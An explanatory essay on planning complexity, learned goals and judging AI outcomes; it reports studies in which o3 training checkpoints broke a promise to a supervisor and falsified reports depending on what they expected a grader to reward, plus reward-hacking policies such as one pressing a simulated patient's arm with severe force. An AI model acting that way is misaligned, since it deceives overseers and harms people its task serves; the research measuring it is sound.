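The search was easy in this example, but Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most computer scientists believe no method solves all of them in polynomial time.

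Planning is hard partly because a problem with a short description can have a very long solution. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes a few lines to describe and 1,048,575 moves to solve. Bylander describes a method that uses little memory even for long plans. To check whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from one state to another, it tries every state as a halfway point and repeats the check on each half. It stores only one halfway point for each halving, so about 20 for a million-step plan. But it repeats the same checks many times, which takes an enormous amount of time.

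A planner can instead keep a record of every state it has visited. Helmert (2009) explains in *Computational complexity of classical planning* that planning takes time polynomial in the number of states, but no known method takes time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. Twenty true-or-false facts give about a million states, which a computer can search in seconds. A hundred facts give about $10^{30}$ states, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all.

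Limiting a planner to simple actions doesn't make planning much easier. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions, as many as the lift ride has. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, are still working on the case of one precondition and one postcondition, which Bylander showed is NP-hard. Bylander did find some easy cases. For example, planning takes polynomial time if each action changes only one fact and never requires a fact to be false. A slightly modified Blocks World fits this description.

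This means that no supplier can promise the hospital a planner that is quick for every building and every set of deliveries. Finding a route on a map is easy because the map has only a few hundred places, but planning gets harder when doors, loads, keys and other robots can all vary independently. Bylander accepts that heuristic methods, which solve most but not all cases efficiently, are reasonable when an approximate answer will do. The robot then needs a sensible fallback for when its planner runs out of time.

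### Planning without knowing the state

STRIPS also assumes that the robot knows every relevant fact and that its actions always work. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) drops both assumptions and considers whether a problem has a plan whose probability of success exceeds some threshold, such as 95 per cent. If the plan can be any length, this question is *undecidable*, which means no program can answer it correctly in every case, however much time and memory it has.

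A deadline makes the planning problem decidable. If the robot has four possible actions and time for 30 of them, there are $4^{30}$, or about $10^{18}$, fixed sequences of actions. There are more plans if the robot can react to what it sees, but the number is still finite, so a program could in principle check them all. "Every ward has its medicine by nine" is therefore an easier goal to plan for than "keep the wards supplied".

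*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, the longer version of the work, extends the result to discounted rewards. A planner can't always determine whether the best return is above an exact threshold, but it can still get very close to that return. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, everything after the first 1,000 steps makes up less than a twenty-thousandth of the largest possible return, so the planner can ignore those steps.

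### Checking a behaviour and constructing one

A third result compares the two approaches more directly. Suppose the robot shares a lift with patients' beds, and the hospital wants a controller that decides who gets it. *Linear temporal logic* can express the requirements:

$$\Box\,\neg(g_1 \wedge g_2), \qquad \Box\,(r_1 \rightarrow \Diamond g_1), \qquad \Box\,(r_2 \rightarrow \Diamond g_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are requests for the lift from the robot and from a bed, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the controller's signals granting them. The symbol $\Box$ means "at every moment" and $\Diamond$ means "now or later". So the controller never gives the lift to both at once, and it eventually grants every request.

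Checking that an engineer's controller meets such a specification is PSPACE-complete. Having a program construct the controller from the specification is 2EXPTIME-complete, a result that goes back to *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989). The time needed can grow roughly as $2^{2^n}$, where $n$ is the length of the specification. Ignoring constants, that is about four billion steps for $n = 5$ and about $10^{19}$ for $n = 6$.

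The usual method, as Finkbeiner describes it in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, treats building a controller as a game. The environment chooses requests, the controller chooses grants, and the controller must win against every possible sequence of requests. To set up the game, the program turns the specification into a state machine, which can be exponentially large. It then makes the machine deterministic, which can enlarge it exponentially again.

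The comparison leaves out the work of the engineer who came up with the controller, so it doesn't show that behaviours are exponentially easier to build than goals. It does show that having a candidate to check makes the problem much easier. A constructed controller can also meet the specification without doing what the designer wanted. Finkbeiner points out that a controller for a specification like this one can ignore the requests and alternate between the two users forever. This meets all three requirements, but it would often send the lift where nobody is waiting. The designer can rule it out by adding requirements, which makes the specification longer. Pnueli and Rosner showed that the construction problem is undecidable if two controllers have to cooperate without seeing the same inputs.

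These are worst cases, and they don't settle how hard typical problems are. Ehlers (2011) notes in *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* that research on constructing controllers continues because specifications in practice tend to have structure that a program can exploit. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022) reports that more tools solved more of the test problems every year from 2018 to 2021. Finkbeiner's examples of real successes include a controller for a standard communication bus inside computer chips and a driver for an Intel network card. In both cases, engineers could state exactly what they wanted in terms of signals, which is rarely possible for a hospital ward.

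### Three layers

A slow planner's plan may be out of date by the time it is finished. If the robot follows it anyway, one wrong turn puts every later step in the wrong place. Gat describes "running researcher syndrome", in which researchers had to chase their robots to press the emergency stop.

The three-layer design from around 1990 addressed this problem. Gat distinguishes the layers by what they store about the past or predict about the future. The *controller* connects sensors to motors, responds within a fixed short time and stores almost nothing. In the hospital robot, it would follow walls and slow down near people. The *sequencer* keeps a record of what has happened so far and chooses which of the controller's behaviours to run, but does not search ahead. The planner, which Gat calls the *deliberator*, makes predictions and takes as long as it needs while the other two layers keep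 the robot running.

Gat also recommends designing each behaviour to detect its own failures, since a behaviour that never fails is impossible on a real robot. His robot Alfred followed walls using sonar, which sometimes bounced off at an angle and made a wall seem to vanish. Alfred ignored any reading much longer than the last good one and kept going on its old heading. After two metres without a good reading, it stopped.

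At a robot contest in 1993, Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had a map but did not know where on the map it was starting. The controller found a wall and followed it, the sequencer recorded the turns, and the planner compared them with the map until only one location matched. The planner then worked out a route. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, and one person had written all the contest code in three days. (Alfred had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so somebody had to tell it when one was near.)

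Alfred's planner could use exhaustive search, which the complexity results seem to rule out, because the maze was small and the planner dealt only with walls and routes, leaving steering to the controller. The layers keep the planning problem small enough to solve, but somebody still has to write and test the behaviours underneath. A robot built this way contains most of a behaviour-based robot, with a sequencer and a planner on top.

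### Learning from a late reward

Training can replace much of this hand-written code, but it creates two problems. One is *exploration*, or finding the rewards. If the route to a ward has ten junctions with four exits each, a robot that picks exits at random will get there without a wrong turn about once in a million attempts ($4^{10}$). Bonuses along the way help if the designer chooses them well. But the robot has to keep exploring even after it has found a route that works. To learn whether the service lift is faster, it sometimes has to take a route that looks worse, and a patient may get medicine late as a result.

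The other problem is *credit assignment*, or working out which actions earned the reward. Suppose a delivery takes 200 decisions and succeeds. The simplest methods make all 200 more likely, including the pointless detour past the kitchen, and rely on many more runs to average out the mistakes. Many systems therefore also train a *critic*, which estimates the future reward $V(s)$ from each state $s$. The part that chooses the actions is the *actor*, and the credit for its action at step $t$ is

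$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward. If the critic's estimate is 0.5 in front of a linen cart and 0.8 inside the service lift, then without discounting, entering the lift earns a credit of 0.3 straight away. But the critic learns from the same late rewards, so its estimates can be wrong too.

Imitation learning largely avoids both problems, because the demonstrator's recorded action at each step is itself the answer the robot should learn.

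### The coin at the end of the level

Even if exploration and credit assignment go well, training may not produce the intended goal. Suppose that during training, the urgent box always goes to the ward at the end of the east corridor. A robot that has learned to deliver urgent boxes and a robot that has learned to go to the end of the east corridor earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't determine which one training produces.

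*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a system keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. The paper's best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of points. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

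When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Although the reward function was correct, the agent had learned something else that matched it in training and was probably easier to learn.

Success rates can hide this by suggesting partial success. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in its path.

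Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was heading for. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then made the wall permeable. An actor aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but this one ran through all 114 times it reached the wall. Although the designers had rewarded getting the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right.

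In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

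In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location. The designer also has to know what to vary, which was easy here because the researchers had created the coincidence themselves.

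### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that minimises an agent's worst expected *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score, instead of maximising its average reward. Suppose the coin is away from the end wall in one training level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1 per cent of its average reward, which may be too little for training to correct, but its regret in that one level is large. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the policy required by the theory. They still depend on the designer's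 software being able to generate levels that reveal the wrong goal.

Planners that learn to propose their own intermediate targets can choose targets they cannot reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a learned estimator to predict whether a target is feasible, so that the planner can reject bad ones, but engineers must then get the estimator right too.

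Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in what agents learn. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with a new target object. After training, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, testing all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

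If an agent's choices are coherent, a single score for each object should predict them:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If $A$'s score is 2 higher, for example, the agent chooses $A$ about 88 per cent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the agent's more frequent choice in the rest. These predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, even though training did not require the agents to be consistent about objects they had never had to choose between.

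The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. A preference from the first stage often persisted after the second, even if the new target lacked the preferred feature. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. Swapping the order of the stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences. This matters for language models, which also go through several stages of training.

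Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences from training history worked well in their mazes, but such findings may be hard to apply to other systems. Their agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

### Testing for reward-seeking

Moving the coin will not help if a model's unintended goal is to satisfy the *grader*, the process that scores its outputs during training. Such a model does whatever it expects the grader to reward, so it will score well in any environment the designers add. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour *reward-seeking* and tests for it by changing what models believe about the grader.

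They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is how much more often the model uses double quotes when the grader is the one who prefers them:

$$R(\text{grader: double, users: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

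The documents have to describe both parties because, in early trials where they described only one, models inferred that the other wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model may recognise this as a test and choose the answer that looks good.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how weakly that version had learned its role. This is plausible, since the original model already leaned towards the grader, but it means the method is less well tested on models that do serve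 users.

They then applied the method to OpenAI's o3, using checkpoints from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but needed it to complete its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
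|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, so its honesty in that condition seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Across the coding-style tests, the pull towards the grader grew on average during training, although the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. Results from these checkpoints do not show how the released o3 behaves.

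Training models to cheat on their tests also increased reward-seeking. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone doesn't always show whether an agent has the wrong goal or is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore also examined a model's internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square, one step at a time. They showed it the whole grid because the language models they tried, including leading ones, did poorly when part of it was hidden.

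The model made optimal moves 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. But when a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Its behaviour is somewhat similar to that of the agent that hoarded keys for chests.

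They then trained *probes*, small networks that read information from a model's internal activity. A probe given the activity from just before the model started reasoning could identify what was in each square about 70 per cent of the time, and it usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves would have been optimal on the map that the probe read out. This suggests that many errors came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

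That figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, some wrong moves would fit a wrong map by chance. The true grid also still predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. Altering the internal activity changed the model's choices only when the researchers altered every layer at once. The probe therefore found information in the model, but the evidence that the model uses it is weaker.

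Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, but concede that the type of probe may have caused the failure. Finding a goal in raw weights is also much harder than finding it in a model's activity while it works, as Arghal and colleagues did.

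Their other argument does not depend on the experiment. A mouse might search for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. Cheese is then its goal partly because the yellow things around it happen to be cheese, and no probe of the mouse's brain would reveal that. The CoinRun agent was in a similar position during training, when going right always led to the coin.

This makes it doubtful that a trained system's goal always has one correct description, but some descriptions still lead to different predictions. "Go to the wall" and "go right" described the CoinRun agent equally well until Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, and it kept going right. Telling the two apart depended on someone thinking of that test, which doesn't rule out any other description that also predicts the agent would keep going right.

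## Judging whether the outcome was the one wanted

An engineer who can't tell which goal a robot has learned can still look at the results of its actions. Judging those results is different from comparing an action with a rule, and it requires information the engineer may not have.

### Two kinds of check

To check a rule, an inspector needs only what the machine sensed and what it did at that moment, $(o_t, a_t)$. If the log has an obstacle at 40 centimetres and the wheels still turning, the robot broke its half-metre rule. To judge a result, the inspector would ideally work out

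$$U(w_T) - U(w_T^{0})$$

Here $w_T$ is the state of the world at a later time $T$, $w_T^{0}$ is the state it would have been in at that time if the machine had not acted, and $U$ scores how good a state is. Every part of this expression is hard to determine.

Judging the outcome later means waiting, sometimes for a very long time. Suppose the hospital will accept one collision in a million trips. A robot with exactly that collision rate would still get through three million trips without a collision about 5 per cent of the time, so the hospital needs roughly that many clean trips to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower. At 50 trips a day, this takes 164 years. In an afternoon, a technician can test whether the robot follows the half-metre rule. Whether the rule prevents collisions is a separate question, which the hospital can investigate by studying stopping distances. An overseer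 (the person or system that judges an AI's actions or results) can avoid some of the waiting by rewarding each step that looks sound, as in process-based training, but is then no longer judging the result.

The state $w_T$ includes things that nobody can see directly. For example, the hospital delivers painkillers to reduce patients' pain, which no scanner measures.

The comparison with $w_T^{0}$ can also change the verdict. Suppose late doses fall from 12 to 8 per cent in the robot's first three months, but also fall from 12 to 9 per cent in a similar wing without a robot, because the hospital hired more nurses. The robot's contribution is then closer to one percentage point than four. This estimate assumes that late doses would have fallen by the same amount in both wings without the robot.

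Finally, people have to agree on $U$. A pharmacist may think a morning went well because every box was on time, while a ward sister may disagree because the robot held up a bed. Some rules about behaviour raise this problem too. Even with a complete log of what the robot did, people could disagree about whether it followed the rule "Be polite to patients".

### Proofs about programs

When rules are precise, engineers can use *formal verification*, which is much better than reading logs. They prove mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. For a long time this took too much work to be practical. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core that manages memory and hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of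 code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project started from *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test already contains most of a specification, since it fixes which code to run and counts a crash as a failure. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the project converted these tests into formal specifications automatically. Claude then proved statements of the form

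$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally on } x$$

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could try only a tiny fraction. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

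The comparison with seL4 makes the new proofs look slightly stronger than they are. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, whereas most of the new ones only rule out crashes and similar failures. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format conforms to the published standard, which is closer to what the seL4 team did. Other groups are also making progress. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof about the complete run of a Linux program on x86, a widely used type of processor that is harder to model than the RISC-V type in Anthropic's project. The proof concerns the machine code itself, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

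All of these proofs are about a model of a system. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that Anthropic's guarantees apply to 239 specified entry points in a modelled processor and operating system. Somebody also has to choose what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions.

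A software library that reads prescriptions could be proven never to crash and still read 5 milligrams as 50. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines such errors, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These errors rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but still isn't reassured to hear that someone has formally verified a system.

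In Jackson and Zave's terms, it has become much easier to show that a program satisfies its specification $S$, but the assumptions $K$ about its environment still have to be true. A proof that the robot halts whenever its sensor reads less than half a metre doesn't show that it will halt for a glass door the sensor can't detect. Engineers could also prove that a goal-directed robot's planner always returns the highest-scoring plan, but they couldn't prove that such plans are good for the wards.

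### Automatic reward design

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems that have to judge results over and over. In these systems, a language model does what Booth and colleagues' participants did by hand, writing a reward, training an agent on it and revising the reward. The aim is to find

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ trains a policy on the reward $R$ and $F$ scores the trained policy. The language model may write any reward it likes if the resulting policy does well on $F$, so the whole method depends on $F$ being a good judge.

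In each round, the language model proposes several rewards as computer code, and a program checks them for errors. The system then trains a policy on each reward that passes, evaluates the policies, and selects which rewards to develop further. In one round of a method called Eureka, for example, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm, and all eight passed the error check. The resulting policies had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent. Eureka kept the best reward, and the model revised it using a record of how each of its components had changed during training.

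The researchers implemented 14 published methods in a common framework and compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Five of the six are *supervised*, meaning they have access to the benchmark's own scores or rewards during the search. These five differ mainly in how they search. Eureka keeps a single winner, REvolve breeds new rewards from several separate populations, RF-Agent explores a tree of revisions, R* splices parts of one reward into another, and CARD trains on one reward per round. The sixth, RDA, is *unsupervised*. It uses an AI judge to estimate, from 20 frames of a video of the policy, how much of the task the policy completed. Each method trained 40 policies per search, except CARD, which trained four.

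REvolve did best on three of the four task groups and RDA on the fourth, but most of the differences were small. The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices, such as showing the language model the environment's source code, and only four clearly helped. Adding a few simple choices to RDA produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall.

The rewards didn't become more similar to the benchmark's hand-written rewards as the search went on. On the robot-arm tasks they became slightly less similar over five rounds, and a reward's similarity to the benchmark's reward did not predict how well its policy performed. Comparing a new reward with a trusted one therefore can't replace judging the outcome.

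### When people watched the results

Two of the researchers then rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated *completion*, whether the policy achieved the task, and *naturalness*, whether it did so in the way they expected.

| Group of tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
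| Meta-World (a robot arm moving objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot arm caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walking or crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The last two correlations are low for opposite reasons. On Assistax, the people's judgements were more favourable than the benchmark's scores, because they could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose but often couldn't tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, their judgements were less favourable, because the benchmark gives points for moving forward while upright even if the movement is nothing like walking.

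Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, but they flailed as they moved, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't just a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

On the Assistax benchmark, a policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch also scored well on the standard reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences, but a designer who looked only at the standard reward would have missed the problem.

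The correlations are rough because only two people, both co-authors of the study, rated the clips. The 95 per cent interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76. On clips that both watched, their completion ratings correlated at 0.83 but their naturalness ratings at only 0.54, so even two colleagues didn't fully agree on what natural movement looks like. The finding about flailing is more secure, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible and other raters would be very unlikely to accept backward hopping as a walk.

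The AI judge's ratings of poor policies matched those of the human raters, but on high-scoring policies it was off by about 0.42 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The signal that guides an unsupervised search may therefore weaken as the policies improve. The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome it was supposed to assess, and people discovered this only when they looked at the clips.

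### Code that passes its tests

These problems also arise in programming, even though a computer can run the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automatic tests with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use. Common problems included missing tests and poor formatting, which the automatic tests did not measure.

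A gap of this kind remains, although that model is nearly two years old and its successors are much better at programming. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

### Judging research before anyone has done it

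Research proposals are even harder to judge, because their results may be years away and experts disagree about what a good result would be. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals written by Claude, with four researchers reading each. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Overall agreement was no better afterwards, at 49 per cent, but it was 68 per cent among the revised judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept the strong-confidence judgements in which the two scores also differed by at least two points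 out of five. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree 77 per cent of the time.

Based on recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17 per cent of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, which more care could fix. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and doing the research might settle these. It would not settle the 21 per cent that came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

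The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time at maximum reasoning effort, but only 48 per cent at low effort. Nearly all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues note were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

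With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of individual models means little. The benchmark also measures agreement with ten people rather than correctness, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Still, the 77 per cent figure shows that these people's judgements are partly predictable, and most of the models barely predict them.

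### Are the two kinds of task drifting apart?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's recent *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* offers some support for this. AI agents in the study devised training methods that significantly reduced ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, all of which public benchmarks could already measure.

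*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as twice as good. By this measure, the best model was 2.3 times as good as the best human attempts, and the figure for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Models have shown no similar progress on TASTE.

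Ease of scoring isn't the only difference between the two benchmarks, though, because TasteVal's models get feedback from each experiment, whereas TASTE's models choose once, from text alone. The rapid growth also depends on Sherburn's choice of measure. Judged by final performance, the leading models are doubling only about every 15 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration. So the evidence that a gap exists is better than the evidence that it is growing.

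AI could help to judge whether an outcome was the one wanted. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. Weaker AI judges agreed less with the experts, so judging seems to improve as models do. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), people labelling messages between teammates chose the same label as the AI judges for 33 out of 40 messages.

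However, matching experts is a modest achievement when the experts agree so little. GPT-6 Astra also compared least favourably with the experts when judging whether an idea was sound, which is probably what a laboratory most needs to know before spending money on it. It isn't obvious how to reconcile these results with TASTE. Perhaps ranking ideas from six systems of varying quality is easier than choosing between proposals from the same system.

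Better tests can also turn an open-ended task into a verifiable one. Anthropic and Theorem replaced "this library is safe to use" with a statement about exiting normally, and Sherburn defined skill in terms of computing power. Both had to leave something out. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of good research judgement, but TasteVal gives every model a fixed problem. The omitted part is close to what TASTE tries to measure, and models do badly on TASTE.

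A judge that agrees with experts on ordinary work may also be less reliable when grading models that have learned to please judges. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but it would explain how a model could keep improving on automatic scores while its users were mostly dissatisfied.

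## What optimisation does to a mistake in the goal

Suppose the hospital lets either robot leave a box on the ward counter if nobody answers the bell within two minutes. This is a mistake, because medicine on an unattended counter can go missing. The line-follower visits each ward at a fixed time and finds the desk empty on 3 visits in 100, so it leaves 3 boxes in 100 unattended.

The goal-directed robot's objective has the same mistake of counting a box as delivered once it has left the drawer. Waiting for a nurse to sign takes five minutes, and leaving the box takes two. The robot's model predicts that the desks are empty during the shift change, so the robot can get more boxes out by nine if it visits as many wards as possible then. If it can reach half the wards in that time, it leaves 50 boxes in 100 unattended.

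A wrong goal can do harm more often than a wrong rule. The rule does harm when the situation it gets wrong happens to arise, but a system that searches for a high score may bring about the situation in which the score is wrong. For both robots, the expected harm per visit is $ph$, where $p$ is the chance of leaving a box unattended and $h$ is the harm from each unattended box. The ward's routine determines $p$ for the line-follower, but the goal-directed robot's own choices partly determine its $p$.

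The search also favours routes that the objective overvalues. The robot will take a bad route if the objective overvalues it, whereas undervaluing a good route only makes the robot take another one and lose some time.

This asymmetry has exceptions. A thief could do the searching instead, by learning the line-follower's timetable and keeping the nurse talking. A planner can also exploit only what its model contains, so a robot whose model doesn't include shift changes would leave boxes about as often as the line-follower.

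### Choosing the best of a thousand

A system doesn't need to plan anything elaborate to run into this problem. It only has to pick the highest-scoring of many options using an imperfect score. Call an option's true value $V$ and the error in its score $X$, so that the proxy is

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose the robot compares 1,000 possible schedules. Across them, $V$ and $X$ each follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. $V$ and $X$ are also independent, so we can't use how good a schedule is to predict how badly the score misjudges it.

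The proxy then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning schedule has an expected proxy score of $1.41 \times 3.24$, or about 4.6. True value and error contribute equally on average, so the schedule's expected true value is about 2.3. If the robot could choose by true value, it would average about 3.2.

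A designer who trusts the score will therefore be disappointed, but comparing more schedules still helps:

| Options compared | Winner's proxy score, normal error | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

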